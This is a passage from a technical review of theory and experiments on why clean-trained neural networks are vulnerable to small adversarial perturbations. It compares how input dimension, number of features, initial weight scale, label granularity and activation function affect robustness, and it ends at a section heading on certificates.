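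The two causes are easy to confuse when looking at individual neurons, because both produce neurons that respond to many features. Neurons also respond to several features when a layer stores perpendicular features along directions that don't line up with its neurons, but this rotation is harmless because the readings don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by two conditions: the feature directions overlap, and a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to a given accuracy. The network with one neuron per label, which maximum-margin training favours for clusters, fails the second condition. It adds 800 clusters into one number, and no decoder can tell from that number which cluster was present. This network is fragile because it sums over features, even though it doesn't store them separately.

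Both causes could operate in one network, for instance if a narrow layer packs its features and a later layer sums over many of them. To separate them, one could train networks on clean sparse coding data with perpendicular features, vary K and the hidden width m independently, and measure the minimal perturbation. Leaving out constant factors, the predictions are:

| Features K | Width m | If packing is the cause | If summing over all features is the cause |
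|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 1,600 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

If packing causes the weakness, widening the layer beyond K should remove it; otherwise, widening should make little difference. In the closest existing result, Vardi and colleagues found that width barely mattered, which is evidence against packing as the cause in their setting. That result is only suggestive here because their training points were not sparse combinations of features.

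Another test of this view is whether attacks transfer between networks. In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, only 5% of attacks transferred between separately trained networks when the inputs were uncorrelated, because each network packed its classes in a different arrangement. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. For perpendicular clusters, however, the perturbation in Frei and colleagues' theorem should transfer even when the clusters are unrelated.

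## Does the input dimension or the number of features set the scale?

The proven radii depend on the input dimension d, the total number of features K, and the number s of features present in each input. The table below lists the radii as relative sizes, without constants or logarithmic factors. The last two columns give values in a million dimensions, first with as many features as dimensions and then with 1,600 clusters. A dash means the result doesn't cover that case.

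| Setting | Relative size | Kind of bound | d = K = 1,000,000, s = 900 | d = 1,000,000, K = 1,600, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and lazy networks, any data | 1/√d | breaking | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Linear classifier that sums over all features | 1/√K | breaking and certified | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| KKT points, cluster model | 1/√K | breaking | – | 0.025 |
| Clean training, sparse coding with K = d | √d/s² | breaking | 0.0012 | – |
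| Network with thresholds, sparse coding | 1/√s | certified | 0.033 | – |
| Network with thresholds, clusters | order 1 | certified | – | 0.125 |

Setting K = d makes the breaking radii that the accounts give all close to 0.001, so measuring a perturbation of that size wouldn't show which account is right. With 1,600 clusters, the accounts differ by a factor of 25.

The radius √d/s² comes from the main theorem of Allen-Zhu and Li, which shows that clean-trained networks misclassify nearly every input under some perturbation of that size. It comes close to 1/√d only when s is close to √d, the most that the theorem allows. At d = 1,000,000 and s = 100 it is 0.1, the same as the radius 1/√s that thresholds protect against, so the theorem shows a gap between the two radii only when s is above d^(1/3). At fixed s the formula grows with d, but it is only an upper bound on the smallest breaking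 perturbation, so extra dimensions don't necessarily make the network safer. K = d in this setting, so the √d could come from either the input dimension or the number of features.

To separate the two, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed. Enlarging an image comes close to this.

### Enlarging images without adding detail

Copying each pixel into a b × b block multiplies d by b² and adds no information, so K and s stay the same however one defines a feature. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits this way and proved that the best achievable robustness, relative to the image's length, doesn't change. Some classifier can protect the original digits against perturbations of length ε exactly when some classifier can protect the enlarged digits against perturbations of length bε. This is because enlarging a perturbation along with its image makes both b times as long.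 Conversely, a classifier for enlarged digits can average each block and then apply the original classifier, and averaging shortens any perturbation by a factor of at least b.

Clean training didn't produce this solution. Shafahi and colleagues found that clean-trained networks became much more fragile as the images grew, even when they measured the perturbation by its absolute l2 norm. An image's norm doubles when its side doubles, so the perturbation's size relative to the image fell faster than 1/√d, which is steeper than the theorems on random networks predict. The researchers tested only one network per image size, so this is weak evidence about the exponent.

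Shafahi and colleagues also trained networks adversarially on digits of 28, 56 and 112 pixels per side. The range of perturbations these networks withstood doubled each time the side length doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers. They conclude that the clean-trained networks were fragile because of the training process, since the data allow more robust classifiers at every image size.

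Shafahi and colleagues also compared two datasets that have nearly the same d and ten classes each. A 56 × 56 digit has 3,136 pixel values, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more fragile, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs. A larger K would fit that explanation, but the datasets differ in many other ways. For example, photographs are harder to classify, which probably leaves smaller margins.

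*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, by Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, presents a theory of why d should matter and a larger version of the pixel-copying experiment. The theory covers ReLU networks with standard random weights, including convolutional ones. Under its assumptions, the squared l2 norm of a class score's gradient averages exactly 1, regardless of depth, width or input dimension.

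In the proof, the gradient at each pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. A neuron with n inputs has weights with average square 2/n and is off half the time, so each step along a path contributes a factor of 1/n to the average squared gradient. This is also the probability of picking that connection in a random walk backwards from the output. Every such walk ends at some pixel, so the contributions add up to 1.

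If the contrast stays the same, an image's l2 norm grows as √d, so the first-order estimate of the breaking perturbation's size relative to the image falls as 1/√d. The proof assumes that whether a neuron is on doesn't depend on the weights, which is only approximately true. It also covers only the gradient, so it doesn't establish how large a perturbation must be to break the network.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks at each size. The networks had the same number of parameters, and their filters covered the same part of the image at every size. Test accuracy didn't depend on image size. The l1 norm of the loss gradient (the sum of its absolute entries) grew on test images in proportion to √d, an eightfold increase from the smallest images to the largest. Attacks with a fixed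 limit per pixel also succeeded more often on larger images. Strong adversarial training removed the dependence on d.

The l1 norm of the gradient is the right measure for attacks with a per-pixel limit. If the gradient is spread over the pixels in the same way at every image size, an l1 norm that grows as √d implies a constant l2 norm, and the relative size of the l2 perturbation needed then falls as 1/√d. But the ratio between the two norms didn't change exactly as √d, so the exponent is only approximate for l2 perturbations.

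On training images, the gradient norms fell during clean training and ended up independent of image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training points, networks return to the gradients they had at random initialization. This would support the view that random weights make d matter. But the difference between training and test images may partly come from measuring the gradient of the loss, which shrinks as a network becomes more confident in the right answer, even if the gradients of its class scores stay the same. Networks are usually most confident on their training images.

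According to the same theory, the relative size of the perturbation that breaks a network also depends on its architecture. If the network reduces the image to a single value per channel only by averaging neighbouring positions, its gradient before training shrinks as 1/√d, and the relative size stops depending on d. The robust classifier for enlarged digits also relies on averaging. Trained networks with averaging layers were more robust than networks that skipped positions instead, but less robust than the theory predicts. The gradients of the networks with averaging layers were about ten times larger after training than before.

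### Shrinking real photographs

Shrinking a detailed photograph also changes d, but it removes detail too. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated their experiment with ImageNet photographs shrunk from 256 pixels per side and found essentially the same dependence on d.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained separate networks on the same images at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. The tasks included recognising 30 kinds of food and identifying which of ten image generators had made a picture. For each network, they reported the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The square root of this figure is roughly proportional to the perturbation's relative size, because shrinking a picture barely changes its average brightness.

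Going from 64 to 400 pixels multiplies d by 39, so if the relative size scales as 1/√d, it should fall by a factor of 6.25, with an exponent of −0.5. The values for the clean-trained networks, calculated from the smallest and largest images, are:

| Network | Food: fall in relative size | Food: exponent of d | Generators: fall in relative size | Generators: exponent of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 5.3 times | −0.45 | 9.6 times | −0.62 |
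| ResNet50 | 2.8 times | −0.28 | 11.5 times | −0.67 |
| EfficientNet | 3.7 times | −0.36 | 2.9 times | −0.29 |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 2.6 times | −0.26 | 5.1 times | −0.45 |

The relative size fell in every case. The exponents average about −0.42, near the prediction, but they vary too much to confirm it. They also don't separate the effect of d from that of K. If larger images contain more usable features, K grows with d, and the relative size would also fall for a network that sums over its features. Identifying the generator probably depends on fine detail that shrinking destroys. Three of the four networks showed a steeper fall on this task than on food, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension has a stronger effect when a task relies on weaker cues.

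The network in the CLIP row resizes every image to 224 × 224 before processing it, so its input dimension never changed, yet the relative size of the perturbation still fell. Larger originals gave the network more detail and the attacker more pixels to change, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The pixel-copying experiments are therefore better evidence that d matters when the number of features is fixed.

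### Data confined to a subspace

Enlarging images by copying pixels adds dimensions but no new directions of variation. A 112 × 112 digit enlarged this way has 12,544 pixels, but at most 784 can vary independently, so these digits lie in a linear subspace of at most 784 dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that clean training leaves a network fragile to perturbations orthogonal to such a subspace.

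They study a two-layer ReLU network with m neurons and no biases. The first-layer weights start as independent Gaussians with variance 1/d, and the output weights are fixed at ±1/√m. Gradient descent trains the first layer on the logistic loss. The data lie in a linear subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, which leaves ℓ dimensions unused. The theorems hold for any number of training examples, with any labels and any arrangement within P.

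Every update to a neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, and these all lie in P. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to P therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training. Clean inputs have no component perpendicular to P, so this part doesn't affect accuracy or the loss, but an attacker can still exploit it by perturbing inputs in those directions.

If k neurons are active at an input, the part of the gradient perpendicular to P has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)), with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). With half of the neurons active and 90% of the dimensions unused, this lower bound is 0.47 for any d. For inputs of length √d and outputs of order 1, the first-order estimate of the perturbation's size relative to the input is of order 1/√d.

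Melamed and colleagues also prove that a perturbation of about this size changes the prediction. When the prediction is positive, they construct the perturbation by adding the leftover weights of all neurons with negative output weights, subtracting those of all the others, and scaling the result. Its effect on each neuron comes partly from that neuron's own leftover weights, whose squared length is about ℓ/d, and partly from interference from the other neurons, which is of order √(ℓm)/d. If ℓ is much larger than m, the neuron's own part dominates, so the perturbation raises the input to every neuron that opposes the prediction and lowers the input to every neuron that supports it.

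For a network with output N(x), the perturbation's length is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active neurons that oppose the prediction. For inputs of length √d, this makes the relative size of order |N(x)|/√ℓ when k′ is a fixed fraction of m. So the theorem's radius depends on the number of unused dimensions. It approaches 1/√d when most dimensions are unused, and K and s don't appear in it. The direction is the same for every input in P, so the perturbation is universal.

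The gradient wouldn't have worked in this proof because it adds up only the neurons active at x, and a step along it could switch on others with unknown effects.

The theorem requires the number of unused dimensions, ℓ, to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), where m is the number of neurons and d is the input dimension. With a million dimensions, 900,000 of them unused, this allows up to about 1,000 neurons. With 784 dimensions, 752 of them unused, it allows up to three. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof. The constant in the bound on the perturbation's length is also large. If a quarter of the neurons are active and oppose the prediction, and the network's output is 1, the bound is smaller than the length of the input only when more than about 2,000 dimensions are unused.

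The network's output must also stay small. They argue that it does for the training points with the smallest margins, because the gradient of the logistic loss becomes negligible once the outputs on those points reach some power of log d.

### The scale of the initial weights

Because the weakness comes from leftover initial weights, making those weights smaller should reduce it. If they have standard deviation β, the gradient perpendicular to P is at most β·√(2kℓ/m). Reducing β from the usual 1/√d to 1/(d√2) lowers this part of the gradient to at most 1/√d, and the first-order estimate in the unused directions then becomes comparable to the length of the input.

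L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, has the same effect. At each step it multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the penalty strength. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and d = 10,000, about 99,000 steps give the same protection as the smaller start. Both results limit the gradient, so neither provides a certified radius.

Melamed and colleagues tested how the scale of the initial weights affects the robustness of three-layer networks. They used two datasets, random points on a sphere in 28 of 784 dimensions and MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They divided the first layer's starting weights by increasing factors, trained the networks, and attacked 200 points. The attacks were either confined to the data subspace, perpendicular to it, or unrestricted. Smaller starting weights made the networks more robust to perpendicular and unrestricted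 attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

This is the clearest experimental sign that fragility has two separate mechanisms. Smaller initial weights remove fragility in the unused dimensions, but not any fragility that comes from how the network combines features within the data's subspace.

A rough calculation shows how the two would combine. Suppose that, within P, the network weighs K perpendicular features equally, as in the linear classifier, and that half of its neurons are active. Let N be its output on a clean input of length √d. The part of the gradient within P has squared length N²·K/d, and the perpendicular part has squared length of about ℓ/(2d). Adding the two gives a first-order relative size of

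1 / √(K + ℓ/(2N²)).

The number of features sets the scale when K is the larger term, and the unused dimensions set it when ℓ/(2N²) is larger. For K = 100 features that span 100 dimensions, and an output of 1:

| Input dimension d | Standard initial weights | Initial weights ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.082 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.082 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 0.014 |

The sum over features alone would give 0.1 in every row. Under these assumptions, a network with standard weights at d = 10,000 is fragile mostly because of its unused dimensions, and reducing the starting weights tenfold makes the number of features the main cause. The calculation has the same weaknesses as the first-order estimate, and trained networks may not weigh their features equally.

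Real images lie only approximately in a small subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST, and 216 do in CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions. Because the other directions still have a little variance, training can change the weights along them too, and the theorem doesn't give the size of that change.

### What remains after long training

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that this weakness disappears at convergence. At a KKT point, every weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so it has no component perpendicular to P. The leftover perpendicular components keep their size during training but become negligible as the rest of the network's weights grow without limit.

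The rough formula above gives the same result, because its second term vanishes as N grows. But when d = 1,000,000 and K = 100, the two terms become equal only at an output of about 71. The logistic loss is then about 10⁻³¹, which is slightly below the level at which Vardi and colleagues stopped training and far below the level at which ordinary training stops. Haldar and colleagues accept that the effect matters for networks trained for a finite time, but they don't consider it the main cause of fragility in unused directions.

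They propose a cause that persists after training converges. They place clusters of low intrinsic dimension (the number of dimensions the signal needs) in a space of larger ambient dimension d, then shift each cluster by its own random vector. The shifts differ between clusters and extend into dimensions the signal doesn't use, so the trained weights have components in those dimensions even at a KKT point. On clean inputs, these components act like extra biases.

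According to the informal version of their theorem, the perturbation needed to fool the network shrinks as the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension grows. It shrinks to zero for per-pixel limits, but they don't claim this for the l2 norm in the informal version. Their assumptions are restrictive. If an unspecified constant in one of them is 1, ten clusters require an intrinsic dimension of more than six million.

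Haldar and colleagues also estimated intrinsic dimension with three methods based on small neighbourhoods of the data, and got 13 to 38 for MNIST and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10. These estimates are far below the 153 and 216 directions that Melamed and colleagues found, because they measure local structure rather than the span of the whole dataset. In noiseless sparse coding data, an input can vary in only s directions near its current value, while the whole dataset spans K. The local estimates are therefore closer to s and the global counts closer to K.

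Both are rough proxies for the number of features. If they were accurate, summing over features would make MNIST's relative size only about 1.2 times CIFAR-10's (the square root of 216/153). That is hard to reconcile with the large difference Shafahi and colleagues found between the two datasets at nearly equal d.

Noise complicates this further by giving the data some variance in every direction. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proves for one data model that convolutional networks learn the intrinsic dimension of the clean images despite fairly large background noise. This suggests that the learned part of a network can reflect the features even when the data fill the whole space. The result is about the network's rank, which measures how many independent directions it uses, and doesn't bound the size of perturbations.

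*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) relates a network's robustness to the dimension of the set of images it assigns to a class. For a range of models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust networks, the paper measures how far an image of random pixels must move to reach such a set. The squared distance was about 600 for the sets of lowest dimension and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Two networks with the same d and the same training data can differ in this dimension, so neither d nor K could fully explain it. But many RobustBench models have had adversarial training, so the trend may not hold among clean-trained networks.

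### An experiment to separate d, K and s

Synthetic data would allow an experimenter to change all three numbers independently. One could place K perpendicular features in d dimensions, draw inputs with s features each, and label them by an equally weighted sum. A suitable grid might use d = 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, K = 50, 200 and 800, and s = 1, 4 and 16. After clean training, a strong attack would estimate the minimal perturbation for each of the 27 combinations. If relative size follows a power law, the accounts predict these exponents:

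| What limits robustness | Exponent of d | Exponent of K | Exponent of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover random weights, most dimensions unused | −½ | 0 | 0 |
| Summing over all features | 0 | −½ | 0 |
| Only the thresholds of a robust network | 0 | 0 | −½ |

Fitting a single power law could mislead if two mechanisms operate together. Their contributions add in the rough formula above, so the fitted exponents would fall between 0 and −½ and depend on the chosen grid. It would be better to fit the inverse square of the relative size, which under the formula is the sum of a term proportional to K and a term proportional to the number of unused dimensions.

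Training should stop at the same output in every run, because the effect of the leftover weights depends on it. The network should have more neurons than features, so that packing features into too few dimensions can't add another weakness. Repeating the runs with smaller initial weights should reduce the dependence on d and leave the dependence on K. Attacks restricted to the span of the features, or to the directions perpendicular to it, would test the same prediction directly. The experimenter should also add noise in every direction, since the argument that leftover weights never change holds only without it.

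No published experiment appears to have varied d, K and s independently and fitted the exponents. Vardi and colleagues varied d and the number of training points, which stand in for features, but they compared the perturbation only with √d. Melamed and colleagues varied the initial scale but kept the dimensions of each dataset fixed. The image experiments changed only the resolution. Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes, but K and d change together in their task.

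## Does the result survive changes in how the network is trained?

Several proofs show that clean training makes a network fragile, but each proof holds only under narrow conditions. The networks have two layers, the features are perpendicular or nearly so, and each label covers a fair share of the clusters. Some proofs also require training to run until the weights reach a KKT direction, or biases that follow a schedule fixed in advance. Most limit the number of clusters or training examples. Some of these conditions may be needed only for the proofs, while others may contribute to the fragility. Later work has dropped several of them. It has also found that two changes to clean training, finer labels and a different activation function, remove the fragility on clustered data.

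### Averaging after finitely many steps

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses gradient descent itself instead of its limit. The data follow the cluster model, with exactly perpendicular centres μ_j and σ = 1. The numbers of clusters with each label differ by at most a constant factor. The two-layer ReLU network has m neurons per label and output weights fixed at 1/m or −1/m. Gradient descent trains the first-layer weights and biases on the logistic loss, from a very small random initialization.

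They prove that every neuron with a positive output weight ends up with a weight vector close to

λ · Σ μ_j/d,

where the sum runs over the positive clusters and λ is the same for the whole network. The other neurons learn the matching sum over the negative clusters, and the biases stay small. The error is smaller than one cluster's contribution to the sum, so every neuron gives nearly equal weight to all the clusters with its label. This is essentially the network with one neuron per label that has a large margin on clustered data. It classifies nearly all clean inputs correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/K), or 1/√K relative to the input, flips nearly all of them.

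The proof expresses each weight vector as its starting value plus multiples of the cluster centres and of the noise in each training example, then tracks how these multiples change at each training step. A neuron that is active on all the clusters with its label moves towards all of them. Under the logistic loss, examples with smaller outputs also contribute larger updates, so clusters with smaller outputs catch up with the others.

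The result holds for any number of training steps from about 1/η, where η is the learning rate, up to a number exponential in roughly √K. Stopping early within this range therefore doesn't make the network robust.

The theorem requires d to be at least of order K^10 and the number of examples to be at least of order K^7. With K = 10 and constants of 1, these bounds are ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. Li and colleagues observed averaging with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, using 1,000 examples and 100 steps, so the effect can occur with far fewer dimensions and examples than the theorem requires.

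### Finer labels

Li and colleagues then gave each cluster its own label. The new network has K outputs, and each output averages a few ReLU neurons without biases. A softmax turns the outputs into probabilities, and the binary prediction is positive if the positive clusters have a higher total probability than the negative ones. They prove that each neuron now lines up with a single cluster centre and that the binary classifier withstands perturbations of order √d. No classifier can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because the centres are only √(2d) apart.

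Finer labels don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues describe a network whose j-th output responds to centre j plus the sum of all the centres with the same binary label. On an input from cluster j, that output is twice the outputs for the other clusters with the same binary label, and the remaining outputs are zero. The network identifies every cluster correctly, yet a perturbation of length about 2√(d/K) flips the binary prediction. So robustness also depends on which accurate network gradient descent finds.

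The image experiments trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, either to separate the first five classes from the last five or to recognise all ten. They did the same with MNIST, where the binary task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The binary score for a ten-class network was the sum of its outputs for one group of five classes minus the sum for the other. On both image datasets and on synthetic clusters, the networks trained with ten labels were more accurate than those trained with binary labels as the l2 attacks grew larger.

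This way of scoring may understate the benefit. For ten noiseless clusters in 3,072 dimensions, a direct calculation gives:

| What the neurons learn | Binary prediction | Shortest breaking perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over clusters | Difference of two outputs | 17.5 |
| One cluster each | Difference of summed outputs | 22.6 |
| One cluster each | Label of the largest output | 39.2 |

Summing the outputs lets an attacker add up small changes across all five opposing clusters. The softmax rule in the theorem behaves more like the last row once the outputs are large.

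The image results could have other causes, because ten labels also give the network more information about each picture, so Li and colleagues also examined the weights. They took a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a two-layer network and trained only those two layers. With two labels, the weights pointed about equally towards the average activations of all five classes in their group, whereas with ten labels they pointed mainly towards one class each.

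Fawzi and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 show that image classifiers trained with ten labels are still very fragile. If each class contains many features, a network could average over them, and only much finer labels would prevent this.

### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two coarse labels and changed the activation function. In their polynomial ReLU (pReLU) network, a neuron with weight vector w and output weight v contributes

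v · max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU output by the (p − 1)-th power of the cosine between w and x, so the neuron responds weakly to inputs that point in directions other than w's.

The robustness theorem compares two classifiers built by hand for K perpendicular clusters with centres of length 1. The first has one ReLU neuron per label, pointing along the average of that label's centres. The second has one pReLU neuron per cluster, with p at least 2. If the dimension is high enough or the noise weak enough, a perturbation of length just over 1/√K can break the first classifier, which withstands slightly shorter ones. The second withstands perturbations of length up to nearly √2/2, or about 0.71, however many clusters there are. With 100 clusters, these lengths are about 0.1 for the first classifier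 and 0.71 for the second.

The power p matters because it removes the advantage of spreading a perturbation over many clusters. Suppose there is one neuron per cluster and an attacker spreads a perturbation of length r evenly over N opposing clusters. Each opposing neuron's input rises by r/√N, so these neurons together contribute N·(r/√N)^p. For r = 0.5 and N = 100, the total is 5 at p = 1, 0.25 at p = 2 and 0.0125 at p = 3, compared with a clean output of 1.

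The power p also changes what the network learns. Min and Vidal analyse the early phase of training, when the weights are still tiny and the neurons change direction much more than length. Each cluster with the neuron's own label pulls the neuron with a strength proportional to the (p − 1)-th power of the cosine between the neuron and the cluster's centre. Suppose a neuron's cosines with two such centres are 0.6 and 0.3. At p = 1 the pulls are equal, so the neuron turns towards the average of the two centres. At p = 2 the pulls have the same 2:1 ratio as the cosines, so the neuron's direction doesn't change. At p = 3 the ratio is 4:1, and the neuron turns towards the nearer centre.

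Margin maximisation changes its preference at the same power. A pReLU network is still homogeneous, so the maximum-margin problem still favours a small parameter norm. For 1,600 perpendicular centres of length 1, with 800 per label and an output of 1 or −1 on each, the smallest values of ‖θ‖² are:

| Power p | One neuron per label | One neuron per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
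| 3 | 90,510 | 3,200 |

A preference for large margins therefore doesn't always produce a fragile network. With ReLU it favours averaging, and with p = 3 it favours learning the clusters separately, although training may not find the network with the smallest norm.

Min and Vidal trained networks of 2,000 neurons on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, starting from very small weights. With p = 1, the trained network was close to the averaging classifier. With p = 3, it was close to the classifier with one neuron per cluster and withstood much larger l2 attacks.

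Min and Vidal also trained pReLU networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Robustness to attacks with a per-pixel limit rose with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ReLU. The neurons did not learn individual digits, however, so the theory for clusters doesn't fully explain the improvement. Raising small numbers to a power also shrinks gradients, so gradient masking is possible. But they found a similar improvement under several types of attack when the networks had to recognise all ten digits.

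In 2024 it was only a conjecture that training from small initial weights leads to these two classifiers. Li and colleagues proved the ReLU half in a slightly different setting, with fixed output weights. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved the other half for p greater than 2. A GMM is a Gaussian mixture model, the kind of data in the cluster model. They also show that no classifier can protect both classes against perturbations of length √2/2, so the trained network is nearly as robust as possible when the noise is weak.

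This theorem assumes squared-error loss and equal numbers of examples from each cluster. With ten clusters and noise of length 0.1, the starting weights must be of order 10⁻⁸⁰, ignoring constants and logarithms. For each cluster centre, there must also be a neuron with the right output sign that starts clearly closer to that centre than to any other centre with the same label. Random starting weights don't meet this last condition in high dimension, but networks with random starts still reached the robust classifier in experiments.

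### Which conditions the fragility needs

For ReLU networks with coarse labels, the evidence on each condition is uneven:

| Condition in the proofs | Does the fragility need it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Apparently not | A four-layer ReLU network was also fragile on clustered data |
| Reaching a KKT direction | No | Li and colleagues prove fragility after finitely many steps |
| Biases on a fixed schedule | Not on clustered data | Frei and colleagues let training set the biases |
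| A limit on training examples | Apparently not | Averaging persisted with 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions |
| Balanced labels | Probably not | The averaging classifier breaks at about 1/√K for any split |
| Nearly perpendicular features | Unclear | Tests on clusters cover only very small correlations |
| A limit on clusters | Apparently not, though simple averaging does | Networks fitted to many random points were still fragile |
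| Small starting weights | No, though averaging at finite time does | Large starting weights create a different weakness |

The fixed bias schedule comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's work on sparse coding data. The results on clusters don't show whether clean training would still produce a fragile network on sparse coding data if training also set the biases.

Frei and colleagues' theorem may depend on the balance between positive and negative clusters only because of its proof technique. With 10 positive clusters out of 1,000, it gives a breaking radius longer than the input, whereas Min and Vidal's theorem on the averaging classifier, which doesn't depend on balance, gives about 3% of the input's length. This inference assumes that training still produces an averaging classifier when the labels are so uneven, which the proof by Li and colleagues doesn't cover.

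Li and colleagues still found averaging when the centres were slightly correlated, with cosines of up to 0.009. But random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in absolute value, so these centres were closer to perpendicular than random ones. Averaging also persisted when the longest centre was 2.3 times as long as the shortest.

A regression problem gives some indication of what stronger correlations might do. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek et al., 2025) considers targets that depend on K directions, where every pair has the same inner product β. When β is below c/(c + K), the solution that averages the directions is a saddle point, which gradient flow can leave. Above that threshold, the averaged solution becomes a minimum. For fixed c, the threshold falls roughly as 1/K, so even weak correlation may encourage averaging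 when there are many features. The result is for a different loss and doesn't measure robustness.

Simple averaging must fail when there are too many clusters, because the signed sum of the centres no longer classifies them correctly. For random centres, interference from the other clusters is about √(K/d) times the signal. At K = d/4, the signed sum misclassifies about 2% of the centres. Yet Vardi and colleagues found small perturbations that break networks fitted to as many as d^1.5 random points, so networks seem to remain fragile even when there are too many clusters for simple averaging to work.

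According to Li and colleagues, averaging also requires a small learning rate and small starting weights. The largest standard deviation they tried for the starting weights was 0.001, whereas the usual choice of 1/√d would be 0.018. Ordinary networks may therefore not average as cleanly as theirs did. They still aren't robust, because larger starting weights leave random components in directions the data don't use. Min and Vidal found that even pReLU networks became fragile when their starting weights were too large.

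### Depth, optimiser and training time

In a 2025 experiment by Min and Vidal with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a two-layer ReLU network was far less robust than the best possible classifier. Increasing its depth to four layers didn't fix this, and neither did using tanh as the activation or training a linear classifier. A pReLU network with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness. Adding depth is therefore unlikely to fix the problem for this kind of data, but this is one experiment and it gives no scaling law for deep networks.

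Less is known about optimisers. Min and Vidal trained their MNIST networks with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, and the ReLU versions were still the least robust. The experiment compared only activation functions, so it doesn't show whether plain gradient descent would have made the networks more or less robust.

*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) examines how long training takes to reach a robust limit. The network has two ReLU neurons and is trained on two points, −1 and 1, with opposite labels. Gradient descent eventually puts the decision boundary at 0, as far as possible from both points. But the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only as 1/ln(t) after t steps, for almost every initialization with a loss low enough that the network already classifies both points correctly.

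The boundary's distance from the midpoint is a ratio whose numerator settles at a constant set by the starting weights and whose denominator grows like ln(ηt). If the constant is 1, the distance is about 0.14 when ηt is a thousand and 0.07 when it is a million. Smorodinsky and colleagues call this convergence prohibitively slow and argue that larger networks could contain the same dynamics. But in this example the network has 86% of the best possible margin when ηt is a thousand, so slow convergence alone wouldn't explain a perturbation a hundred times smaller than necessary. They also warn that guarantees derived for gradient flow may not apply to Adam.

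### Is clean training itself to blame?

On clustered data, clean training alone can't be the cause of fragility, because changing only the labels or the activation function produces a network with robustness of the best possible order, without training on adversarial examples. But the choices that lead to fragile networks are common, since ReLU is a standard activation and labels usually name broad categories without identifying the subcategories. The loss probably matters less, because Min and Vidal's 2024 analysis of robust pReLU networks uses the same logistic and exponential losses as the theorems on fragile ReLU networks.

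Both remedies, pReLU and feature-level labels, have proofs only for s = 1, where each input contains one feature that a label or neuron can single out. A theorem for sparse coding data with many features per input would help to decide between the two explanations. If clean training with either remedy reached a certified radius of order 1/√s, the usual labels and activation would be the cause of the fragility. If the networks still broke at about 1/√K, the cause would be more general. Min and Vidal name unions of subspaces, which include noiseless sparse coding data, as a direction for future work.

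For images, an experimenter could train the same architecture on the same pictures with 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 nested labels. All the networks would then do the same two-way task, using the group of the largest output as the prediction. Suppose there are K perpendicular features, divided equally among L labels, and the network averages the features within each label. A direct calculation then gives a minimal perturbation of relative size √(L/(2K)). For K = 10,000:

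| Number of labels L | Predicted relative size |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 |

The minimal perturbation should grow about 22-fold from the first row to the last if coarse labels cause the fragility, but barely change if clean training produces fragile networks regardless of the labels.

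## How large must the perturbation be at least?

An experiment of this kind would measure robustness by attacking each network, which gives only an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. A network that seems 22 times more robust might just be harder to attack. To rule this out, we need a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation shorter than some length changes the network's prediction. Certificates exist for any ReLU network, but for clean-trained networks the certified length can be hundreds of times smaller than the perturbations that attacks find.

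### The certificate and a small example

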